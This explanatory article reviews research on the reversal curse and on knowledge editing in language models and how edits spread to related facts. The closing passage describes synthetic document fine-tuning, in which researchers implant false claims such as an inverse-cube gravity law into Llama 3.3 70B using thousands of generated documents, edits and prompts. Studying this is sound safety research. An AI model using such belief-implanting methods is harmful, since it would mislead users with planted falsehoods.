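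Models still fail as severely as they did in 2023 on newly taught facts, where experimenters control the order. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) taught invented facts to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and included many other facts in both orders as examples. Standard training left its accuracy in reverse near zero, including on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the same failure in a model with a billion weights. It learned sentences such as "Alice's husband is Bob" but could not name Bob's wife until the researchers changed the training data.

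In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) used a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could already reason in writing. They also trained it to produce each celebrity's name without a description. This addressed the bias that Lampinen and colleagues had found, because the model had now practised giving every name as an answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still failed to name people from their descriptions, even with 16 attempts per question.

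Chaudhry and colleagues then trained the model to reason about what it had learned, and it began to get some of the names right. In one successful case, the question described a record-breaking free-diver. The model wrote down celebrities' names one at a time and recalled what each was known for, rejecting an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist and an astronaut. Each check went from name to description, as in training, so the model found the diver without recalling the fact in reverse.

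This search works only if the model guesses the right name and then correctly recalls what that person did, and it often failed at the recall. Its accuracy on a single attempt remained low, well below its accuracy when the sentences were in its prompt. It did much better on reversals it could work out by combining other facts it had learned.

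## What causes the reversal failure, and do the remedies join the two directions?

A model trained on "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" learns to predict the film from the name. It does not learn to predict the name from the film, because it predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Training on "A is B" therefore raises P(B | A), the probability of B given A, but does not directly raise P(A | B).

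Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this explanation on GLM, a family of models that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks from the words on both sides. They fine-tuned two sizes of GLM on sentences about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, always with the name first. Both models got 0% of the reverse questions right after next-token training, but 88% and 74% after blank-filling on the same sentences. Since the models and facts were the same, the difference must come from the training objective.

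### The forward probabilities already determine the answer

A model with accurate forward probabilities has enough information to answer the reverse question. Suppose only three people could have directed the film. The table shows how likely each name is before we know anything about the film, and how likely the film is to follow each name.

| Name | P(name) | P(film given name) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
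| Daphne Barrington | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Tomas Verrill | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Ines Barrington | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

Bayes' rule gives the reverse probability by dividing Daphne's product by the sum of all three:

P(Daphne | film) = 0.180 / (0.180 + 0.025 + 0.015) ≈ 0.82

The model cannot compute this number in one pass. It would output each of the three forward probabilities if given the corresponding name, but the reverse question gives it the film. To apply Bayes' rule, it would have to run once for each name, weight the results and compare them. Written reasoning makes a rough version of this possible, as in Chaudhry and colleagues' free-diver example.

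Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the problem more generally. The probability of seeing A and B together can be split up, or *factorized*, in two ways:

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

The two sides are equal for any true probability distribution, but a network's estimates of them can differ because training on "A is B" fits only the left side. A text of D tokens has D! factorizations, one for each order of prediction, and ordinary training uses only one. On this account, the failure affects more than simple reversals. For example, a model might memorise a database of footballers in which each name comes before the player's details, yet invent names when asked who played in a certain position.

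### What training leaves out of the weights

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, studied a simple model that stores everything it learns in a single table of weights. In the simplest case, each entry measures how strongly the model predicts a particular next token from a particular input token. Training on x followed by y raises the entry from x to y, but not the entry from y to x. They proved that the error on the training sentences can become arbitrarily small while the error on a reversed pair stays large. This holds even if the training data contain every other pair in both orders, which fits Berglund and colleagues' finding that adding examples of other pairs in both orders did not help.

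Ma and colleagues proved a related result for a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with only one layer. We can divide its weight matrix into four blocks, according to what the input is and what the model might output:

| | Input: a name | Input: a film |
|---|---|---|
| **Output: a name** | identity | reverse |
| **Output: a film** | forward | identity |

Training only on forward facts produces positive weights in the forward block for each name paired with its own film, but leaves the reverse block at zero. When the input is a film, every name therefore gets the same score, and the model does no better than chance. The proof assumes that attention is fixed and that every name is a single token, so it explains how the failure can arise but does not describe a full-sized model in detail.

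### The same entity in two roles

The training objective doesn't fully explain the reversal failure. Training data contains many relations in both directions, so models could in principle learn that "directed" and "was directed by" are inverses and apply this to new facts. Wang and Sun (2025) found in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that standard transformers can do this if they don't have to process written names.

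Wang and Sun represented each invented entity with its own *embedding*, a list of numbers inside the network, instead of a name. The models were trained on both directions of some facts and only one direction of others. When asked for the missing directions, they usually ranked the correct entity first or close to it. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When Wang and Sun gave the entities two-token names instead, accuracy on reversals fell to 0%.

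Next-token prediction therefore doesn't rule out reversal in every transformer. Zhu and colleagues' 2024 proof for their simplest model keeps the embeddings fixed, whereas Wang and Sun's models could adjust them. Wang and Sun's models also used the same embedding for an entity as a subject and as an answer, so what a model learned about it in one role could carry over to the other.

A model that reads and writes names has no such guarantee. It represents the subject in its early layers, as it reads the name, and the answer in its later layers, as it prepares to write. Wang and Sun suggest that the model fails to *bind* the two representations, so it doesn't treat Daphne Barrington as the same entity when her name moves from subject to answer. They take the term from cognitive science, where the binding problem is how a brain or a network combines information spread across it into a whole.

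They also propose a second cause, which they call *entanglement*. Suppose the names of entities a and b activate overlapping sets of units in the network, with activation patterns α and β. If L is the model's error and η is the size of a training step, one step changes the representation of a by:

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the change that would reduce the error for a. The second is a side effect of learning about b, and it grows with the overlap α·β. Learning about Ines Barrington could therefore disturb what the model has learned about Daphne.

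Wang and Sun tested both ideas by redesigning the model to predict the internal representation it forms when reading the answer's name, rather than the name's tokens. An entity then had the same representation in both roles, and the model could reverse many facts it had learned in one direction. It did worse when the network was deeper or when more entities shared a first or last name, as the entanglement hypothesis predicts. Adding a component that gave each distinct name a separate place in memory improved the results considerably. The same component did not help a standard transformer, which suggests that the mismatch between roles is the main obstacle.

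The redesigned model could also draw new conclusions from the facts it had stored. It could work out Z from the separate facts that X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y equals Z, then use that value in later steps. On problems with hundreds or thousands of such facts, it did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their prompts.

This is the most direct attempt to join the two directions, but there is only indirect evidence that it identifies the cause of the reversal failure in ordinary language models. The experiments used small models and artificial names, and the researchers had to specify where in the network an entity would be represented. Wang and Sun present the binding account as a conjecture. They also argue that other remedies do not address the underlying problem, because these remedies still do not store the two directions as one fact.

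### Training on reversed text

A simple remedy is to train the model on the missing order too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. To the model, the reversed text is rather like a second language that can be distinguished from the original by its word order.

Accuracy depends on the size of the reversed pieces. Reversing the Barrington sentence word by word gives "Time Through Journey A directed Barrington Daphne", which teaches the model to produce the name backwards. Keeping names and titles intact gives "*A Journey Through Time* directed Daphne Barrington". In a test with invented entities, word-by-word reversal gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names. Keeping the names intact gave 100% for both. Reversing random segments also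 worked if the segments could be at least as long as the names.

Golovneva and colleagues then fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on Berglund and colleagues' facts about celebrities. For facts with the name first, accuracy on reverse questions rose from 0% to 89.7% with intact names and to 99.0% with random segments. For facts with the description first, where the model had to produce the description from the name, only random segments helped much, raising accuracy from 4% to 70%.

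Their results on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies suggest that the model had learned a second sequence rather than a fact it could use more flexibly. After training that included reversed biographies with names left intact, it could give a person's full name from all six biographical details 99% of the time, but almost never from the birth date alone. Some people may have shared a birth date, but that would not bring the score down to zero. The name came after all the other details in the reversed biographies, so the model had learned to produce it from those details together. When asked for only the last name, it was right 0.3% of the time, because it had learned to produce the last name after the first.

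Reversing text can also lead a model to false conclusions, since "Alice likes Bob" does not imply "Bob likes Alice". When Kitouni and colleagues swapped entities without marking the text as reversed, their model confused the two directions of a relation in 44% of cases. Adding a marker removed these errors. Training on reversed text seems to reduce a model's general ability only slightly. Golovneva and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train two models with 1.4 billion weights each, one on ordinary text and the other on half as much text in both directions. When the text was reversed in random segments, the second model averaged 48.8% on standard benchmarks, against 49.4% for the first.

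### Masked and diffusion models

Masked training hides some tokens in a text and has the model recover them from the rest. If it hides "Daphne Barrington" but not the film, the model has to predict the name from the film, which directly trains P(A | B).

Kitouni and colleagues found that reverse recall depends on how much text is hidden during training. BERT, a masked model from 2018, learned with about 15% of the tokens hidden. At a fixed rate like this, part of a long name usually stays visible and makes the rest easy to guess, so the model gets little practice at producing a whole name. They instead varied the rate at random between 0% and 100%. On a simple task of matching keys to values, reverse accuracy was 100%, compared with 0% for next-token training. In a test on invented biographies, the model named 68% of people from their birth dates, again compared with 0%. However, reverse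 recall took much longer to learn than forward recall, and the gain on real Wikipedia text was modest, from 4.3% to 7.9%.

Lv and colleagues adapted Llama models, which normally predict the next token, to use later words during training. When the training text gave a celebrity's name before the description, reverse accuracy rose from 0% to about 70%. When the description came first, the correct answer became more probable, but the models still hardly ever produced it.

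Masked diffusion models combine random masking with full-scale text generation, starting from hidden tokens and gradually filling them in. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* compares them with ordinary language models after fine-tuning on facts in one direction. On the T-REx set of facts, the diffusion model LLaDA answered 81.5% of the reverse questions correctly, compared with 2.8% for Llama 3.1 and 0% for Qwen 3.5, a more recent reasoning model.

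Hiding tokens does not fully explain this success. Training on "[hidden] is B" teaches the model to find A when B comes *after* the gap, but in the reverse question "B is [hidden]", B comes before it. The analysis shows that, in a one-layer model, B's contribution to the score for A is a product:

attention from the gap to B × stored evidence that B suggests A

The attention depends on where the words are, but with the position encodings most current models use, the stored evidence does not. Learning one arrangement can therefore help the model with the other. A small model's reverse accuracy on ten-token sequences ranged from 11.5% to 99.8% depending on how it encoded position, which supports this explanation.

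### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to add statements that link an entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an *identity bridge*. It requires no reversed facts or new training objective. The statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but they affect which weights training produces.

In the matrix above, the new statements require positive weights in the two identity blocks. Many matrices would fit both these statements and the forward facts, but Ma and colleagues show that training favours one with a small *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values and a rough measure of its complexity. In a simplified example with one couple, the two identity weights and the forward weight are 1. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if the reverse weight is 0, but falls to 2, the lowest possible value, if the reverse weight is also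 1. Training therefore fills in the reverse weight even though the training data don't include the reverse fact.

Ma and colleagues tested the remedy on a model with a billion weights, using 100 couples and 100 parent-child pairs they invented by matching names at random. Adding the plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice" to the forward facts left reverse accuracy at 0%. Accuracy rose to about 50% only when they rephrased the statement as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times.

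Longer names lowered accuracy, from nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers to only about 10% for three-token names. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, copying the name in the question and answering that Bob's wife is Bob. In the simplified matrix, the forward and reverse weights both come from one pattern that links the couple, which is some reason to call the two directions joined. Ma and colleagues measured only the language model's answers, so we can't tell whether the same is true of its weights.

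### One fact or two entries?

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models that had overcome the reversal failure to see whether they stored each fact once, in a form that worked in both directions, or stored a second entry for the reverse direction. They call A the *source* of a fact and B its *target*. The test facts appeared in training only from A to B, and the models then had to name A when given B.

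They used four datasets:

- *Simple Reversal* has 1,000 artificial entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse.
- *Nonsense Entities* compares invented things, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon".
- *Fictional Celebrity* is the set by Berglund and colleagues.
- *Semantic Structure* is a hierarchy of 110 categories with made-up names, in which dogs might be "gruds" and mammals "abmes".

The experiments on the first dataset used small models trained from scratch. Those on the other datasets compared a version of BERT with Gemma 3 4B. BERT learned by ordinary masking. Gemma was given a copy of each text with some tokens hidden and learned to predict the full text that followed, token by token. Both methods led to correct reversals on all four datasets, where standard training had failed.

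Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without ever hiding the source, so that the models no longer had to work out A from B. They did this on the three datasets where the change was clearly defined:

| Dataset | Masked model | Next-token model with masked copies | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
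| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The source still appeared in every example, and the models had to predict the relation and the target, but they could not name the source in the test. In a further experiment, a masked model that never had to predict the target could not complete "A is …" with B, even though the training examples gave the fact in that order. It seems that these models learn to produce an entity only if training makes them predict it. The identity bridge is compatible with this, since it makes the model predict Alice, although never from Bob.

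The successful models had learned more than a loose association between two names. Given "glon are more dangerous than", they never answered "femp", which would have reversed the meaning of the training sentence.

To find out how the models stored the two directions, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded their internal states just before the models supplied the missing entity. They measured the distance between the states for a fact and its reverse, averaged over 20 facts. If both directions drew on one stored fact, the two states should be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts. But they were far apart in both kinds of model, and in the masked model the reverse of a fact was about as distant as an unrelated fact.

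Two states could be far apart and still be related in a regular way. In some models of word meaning, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". A model might likewise have one standard step that turns any fact into its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish steps between a fact and its reverse from steps between two different facts. In the next-token model with masked copies, the probe could not distinguish reversal steps from steps to unrelated facts. In the masked model, it mostly failed to distinguish them from steps to other facts about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both models probably store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries.

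Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that their probe can detect only linear structure, so the models might still convert facts into their reverses by a nonlinear rule. The forward state has to produce B and the reverse state has to produce A, so we would expect some distance between them even if both came from a single stored fact. It is more informative that the two states were not especially close compared with those for other facts.

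The shared evidence in masked diffusion models is compatible with this conclusion because it links two ways of getting from B to A, one with B after the gap and one with B before it. Getting from A to B uses another entry in the same weight matrix. A masked model could therefore share evidence across word orders and still store the two directions of a fact separately. Measuring internal states cannot settle whether the entries are independent. To test this, researchers would have to change the fact in one direction and check whether the model's answer in the other direction also changes.

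## When one fact is edited, do its consequences change too?

*Knowledge editing* means changing one fact in a model without retraining it from scratch, either by making a small, targeted change to the weights or by putting an instruction in the prompt. For example, if an edit replaces Daphne Barrington with Ines as the director of *A Journey Through Time*, the model should name a different person as the director's sister but the same studio. The other facts that should change or stay the same after an edit are its *ripple effects*.

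### A layer as a memory

Many later editing methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, after searching for the part of a model that recalls facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They then reran each prompt with random noise added to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single internal state from the first run. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and little came from attention.

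Meng and colleagues therefore treat a feed-forward layer as a memory. When the model reads the last token of a subject's name, a list of numbers called the *key* enters the layer's weight matrix W, and another list called the *value* comes out:

Wk = v

The key k stands for the subject, and the value v contains what the model recalls about it. To make an edit, they first find the subject's key, k\*, by averaging over short random texts that end with the subject's name. They then search for a new value, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer but hardly affects how it continues "*A Journey Through Time* is a". The last step changes the matrix so that the old key returns the new value:

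Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the desired value and the value the layer now returns. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the directions in which keys usually point, and its inverse makes the change smaller in those directions. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row of numbers, so it has *rank one* and responds to only one direction of input.

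Suppose that keys and values have two numbers each instead of thousands. The first number in a value is the evidence for Daphne as director, and the second is the evidence for Ines. If C is the identity matrix, it drops out of the formula. The edited film has the key (1, 0), and the new value should be (0, 2):

```
 W    =  | 2  1 |     change  =  | -2  0 |     new W  =  | 0  1 |
         | 0  0 |                |  2  0 |               | 2  0 |
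```

The table shows the result for this film and for two others that Daphne directed.

| Film's key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited film | (2, 0), Daphne | (0, 2), Ines |
| (0, 1), a second film | (1, 0), Daphne | (1, 0), Daphne |
| (0.6, 0.8), a third film | (2, 0), Daphne | (0.8, 1.2), Ines |

The second film's key has nothing in common with the edited film's key, so the model's output for its director stays the same. The third film's key overlaps with the edited film's key, and the model now outputs Ines as that film's director too.

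ROME is very successful by the usual measure, with GPT-2 XL giving the new answer 99.8% of the time on a question-answering test of 10,000 facts. But Meng and colleagues found that an edit works in only one direction. This fits the view that models store a fact and its reverse separately, although ROME ties the change to the film's key, so we would expect it to have little effect on a question that mentions only Ines anyway.

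### Six tests of an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argued that researchers should also check the facts around an edit. Their example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They set six criteria, each of which covers facts within two steps of the edit:

| Criterion | Example | After the edit |
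|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe now counts, since Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
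| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

Cohen and colleagues describe their benchmark, RippleEdits, as a set of 5,000 edits, but the groups they list add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent real facts, 1,000 false statements about random entities, and 1,000 false statements about popular ones. They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions that relied on facts the model had already learned. A failure therefore can't be due to the model never having learned a relevant fact, such as who founded Paisley Park Records.

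They tested ROME and two other methods: MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts and several layers, and MEND, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes. Average accuracy over the six criteria was between 38% and 66%. Scores on aliases were always at least 86.8%, while scores on the other criteria were generally lower and varied greatly. With ROME on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, logical generalization was 53.8% for random entities but 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on popular entities.

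When the model failed to give the new answer about a consequence, it often stopped giving the old one too. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 such failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights. The model repeated the old answer in only 20.5% of them, gave an evasive reply such as "unknown" in 45%, and gave another wrong answer or irrelevant text in the rest.

As a baseline, they left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This method did best overall. On the random entities, LLaMA averaged 82.5% with it and 48.7% with ROME. On Grimm's account, understanding requires a person to be able to answer questions about what would follow if something were different. Models answer this kind of question fairly well when given the prompt. This doesn't show that their stored knowledge can be revised, because the old fact is still in the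 weights and returns as soon as the prompt is gone.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on questions that depend on a chain of two to four facts. One chain links the film *WALL-E* to its creator, the creator's employer and the employer's headquarters. Before editing, the answer is Emeryville, where Pixar has its headquarters. The edits make James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow, his employer, to Beijing, so the answer should become Beijing.

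After ROME edits, Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, reproduced 99.7% of the new facts correctly. For 92.1% of the chains, it could reproduce every fact individually. But it answered only 6.9% of the chain questions, down from 30.2% before editing, although Zhong and colleagues counted a question as correct if the model answered any of three wordings correctly. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it answered 12.1%, down from 36.1% before editing. The low scores before editing show that such questions are already hard for models, but the edits removed most of the model's ability to answer them. In September 2024, Zhong and colleagues corrected this set of questions because some of its edits conflicted with each other. Those conflicts should matter little here, since they edited the model for one question at a time.

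### When the question leaves out the name

Later methods mainly try to do less damage. *AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a constraint on the change to the matrix, Δ. If the columns of K₀ are the keys of facts that should stay the same, the change must satisfy:

ΔK₀ = 0, and therefore (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

The layer then returns the same values as before for all those keys. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) go further and also remove from the key whatever the subject shares with many others, such as being a proper noun. They tested both methods on 100 edits of popular entities from RippleEdits. The table compares their results with those Cohen and colleagues got by prompting GPT-3, a much larger model, about popular entities. Because of this mismatch, only big differences between the last column and the others mean much.

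| Criterion | AlphaEdit | SUIT | GPT-3, edited by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Compositionality I | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Compositionality II | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Subject aliasing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Preservation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relation specificity | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

MEMIT also scored 0.00 on the third criterion in this test. Cohen and colleagues had measured 21.2% for MEMIT on popular entities with GPT-2, so the zero may depend on the model or the small sample.

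The third criterion may be so hard because of how these methods form the key. An editor attaches the new sibling to the key that the model forms on reading "Prince". The question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain that name, so the model forms a different key, for which the edited layers return much the same value as before the edit. The model may later work out that the founder is Prince, but by then the computation has passed the edited layers (layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3). A question about the professions of Prince's siblings does contain the name, so the model can retrieve Carminowe in these layers and look up the profession later. An alias such as "Prince Roger Nelson" also names the person directly, and the perfect scores suggest that its key is similar enough to the one for "Prince".

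If this explanation is right, an edit to a later layer should work better when the edited fact is the second of two the model needs. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. They used ROME to edit different layers of GPT-J and asked it *two-hop questions* from MQuAKE, which require two facts joined by an entity that the question doesn't name. An example is "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" One edit changes the first fact, so that the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower. Another changes the second, so that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

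| Edited layers | Correct when the first fact is edited | Correct when the second fact is edited |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

The single-layer results match the prediction. Later edits work worse for the first fact and better for the second, although accuracy for the second is still low at 10.0%. One reason it is low is that late edits are sensitive to wording. On a rephrased question about the second fact alone, accuracy fell from 79.7% with an edit at layer 5 to 28.1% at layer 20. He and colleagues found that the keys for two wordings of a prompt become less alike in deeper layers, with average cosine similarity falling from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.)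 Dividing each two-hop score by the score on the rephrased question adjusts for this sensitivity, and the result rises from 5% at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20.

Copying the edit into six layers gave the best result, 39.8%, but this is weaker evidence for the explanation than the improvement from the edit at layer 20. When the second fact is edited, the answer to the two-hop question is the edited answer, here "Spain", so a model that outputs "Spain" too readily will get the question right by accident. There are signs of this with six copies, since accuracy on the unedited first fact dropped from 74.9% to 50.1%. The score on a separate test of whether edits leave facts about similar subjects unchanged also fell, from 76.3 to 17.0. The edit at layer 20 caused no such drop in accuracy on the first fact.

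### Changes that spread to the wrong facts

Edits also change a model's answers about facts that have no logical connection to the edited one. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to predict which facts change by comparing the *gradients* of pairs of facts. A fact's gradient shows how the model's answer would respond to a small change in each weight. If two gradients point the same way, a change that affects one fact should affect the other. Edits tended to spread better to related facts when the gradients were more similar, with correlations of up to 0.85.

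Statements can have similar gradients even when they should not change together. In one example, an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. The models then also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the original sentence and its negation were very similar. When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", the answer that follows from the edit. Edits in one language usually failed to carry over to another, and the gradients in the two languages had almost no similarity.

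In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) found a simpler measure that predicts the changes better. Before any edit, they recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each subject, in a single layer, and calculated the cosine similarity for pairs of facts. They then edited one fact in each pair and measured how far the model's output for the other shifted. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and shift was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for the gradient measure. The pairs included facts from unrelated fields, so an edit about politics could disturb an answer about music. The edit in the numerical example disturbed the third film in the same way, since that film's key overlapped with the edited film's key.

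Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which tends to raise a correlation. They also measured only the size of a shift, not whether the new answer was right. Both studies still suggest that an edit's effect on another fact depends on how similar the model's internal states are for the two facts, and only sometimes on whether one fact follows from the other.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, found that edits to GPT-J, averaged over five methods, changed about 63% of the neighbouring facts that should have changed, but also broke about 65% of those that should have stayed the same. Facts that should have stayed the same broke more often the closer their keys were to the edited fact's key. Facts that should have changed did so most often when their keys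 were moderately close. Very close keys could interfere with the change when the facts needed different new answers.

Their remedy uses logical rules to work out the neighbouring facts in advance and plans all the new values together. It also rejects edits that seem likely to fail, which were about 4% of edits on Llama 3. Llama 3 scored 72.1% on logical generalization with this method and 60.5% with AlphaEdit. These figures are not comparable with AlphaEdit's 0.21 in the earlier test, because here every method received the neighbouring facts as additional edits. Editing each consequence into a model can make its answers more consistent, but the model has not inferred those consequences from the changed fact.

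### Crude edits or separate facts?

These failures might reflect the editing methods more than the model's knowledge. An editor forces a new output for one key, and the model's earlier training did not prepare it to absorb that kind of change. In a study by He and colleagues, the original answer was still among the model's ten most likely next tokens after 46% of edits, and they suggest that the edit outweighs the old fact without removing it. Edits are also imprecise. For prompts about neighbouring subjects, Park and colleagues estimated that 81% of AlphaEdit's effect in the first edited layer came through features that many subjects share.

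With SUIT, which makes more precise edits, the corresponding share was 2%, and there was much less damage to other facts. After 1,000 edits, Llama 3 gave 74.2% of its original answers about neighbouring subjects, compared with 31.0% after AlphaEdit. But SUIT scored only slightly higher on logical generalization, and it scored 0.00 when the question left out the edited subject's name. Crude editing methods therefore probably explain much of the damage to other facts, but they explain less well why the consequences fail to change.

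A more general reply is that if a model used one stored entry for every question about Prince's siblings, replacing that entry should change all the answers, however clumsily the editor did it. A lack of reasoning ability doesn't fully explain the failures either, because models can make many of the same inferences when the new fact is in the prompt. But the reply assumes that the editor replaced the entry. If the old fact is still there, the question about Paisley Park Records may lead the model to it, even if the model had only one entry before the edit. The results show that the new fact is not connected the way a well-integrated fact would be, but they are weaker evidence about facts the model learned in training. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching the new fact through further training on many documents that treat it as true.

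*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives three possible reasons for a failed edit: the method may be poor, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may not have a single set of beliefs because it learned to imitate many authors who disagree. Current tests cannot easily distinguish between these reasons.

It is also often unclear what ought to change. Suppose a reliable source says that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country, and philosophers have no agreed method for deciding which possibility is closest to the world as we know it. Similarly, if the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new residence could be any of many places. The right conclusion also depends on what else one believes, so two rational people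 can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

RippleEdits has a problem of this kind. In Cohen and colleagues' example, Prince's mother should stay the same when Prince gains a sibling, but one of their logical rules infers a person's mother from a sibling's mother. If Carminowe is now Prince's brother, one of them could have a new mother, or they could be half-brothers, and the edit does not determine which.

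To get round this, Hase and colleagues created an artificial world in which they could always calculate the right revision. They trained a small language model, with 83 million weights, on sentences about 100,000 facts. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person was educated affected their likely occupation. A Bayesian model, which updates its probabilities according to the evidence, supplied the correct answers after each edit. They then changed facts in the language model with a light form of fine-tuning, which does not depend on finding a subject's key. The language model always learned the new fact. But when that fact should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, it gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. It had also failed to learn what words such as "and" and "not" mean, so a larger model might do better.

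The uncertainty about what should change could account for part of the low scores on logical generalization, where the benchmark's rules may be too strict. It does not affect the question about Paisley Park Records, because if Prince founded the label and Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then the founder must have a sibling called Carminowe. It also does not affect MQuAKE's chains, where the edited and unedited facts together lead to a single answer.

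## Do facts learned from documents spread further than edited ones?

Models normally learn a fact from many texts that mention it in different settings. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* imitates this more closely than editing does. Researchers choose a claim, have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers that treat it as true, and train another model on them. If the trained model still failed to infer what follows from the claim, an overly narrow change to the model would be a less likely explanation than it is with editing.

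Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with editing and prompting. They measured *belief depth*, the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from a model's original training. (Whether models have beliefs at all is a separate question.) Belief depth has three parts:

- *Generality*: the model uses the claim in tasks that are only indirectly related to it.
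- *Robustness*: the model keeps to the claim when it reasons for longer or when someone argues against it.
- *Internal similarity*: the model's internal states for the claim resemble its states for statements it already treats as true.

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility:

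| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data end | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the training data end | 5 | The Assad regime crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

For each claim, the researchers prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and possible implications. For the document method, a language model turned the description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which the researchers mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts and used the most effective one. For editing, they split the description into single-sentence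 claims and applied AlphaEdit to them.

### Cakes at 450°F

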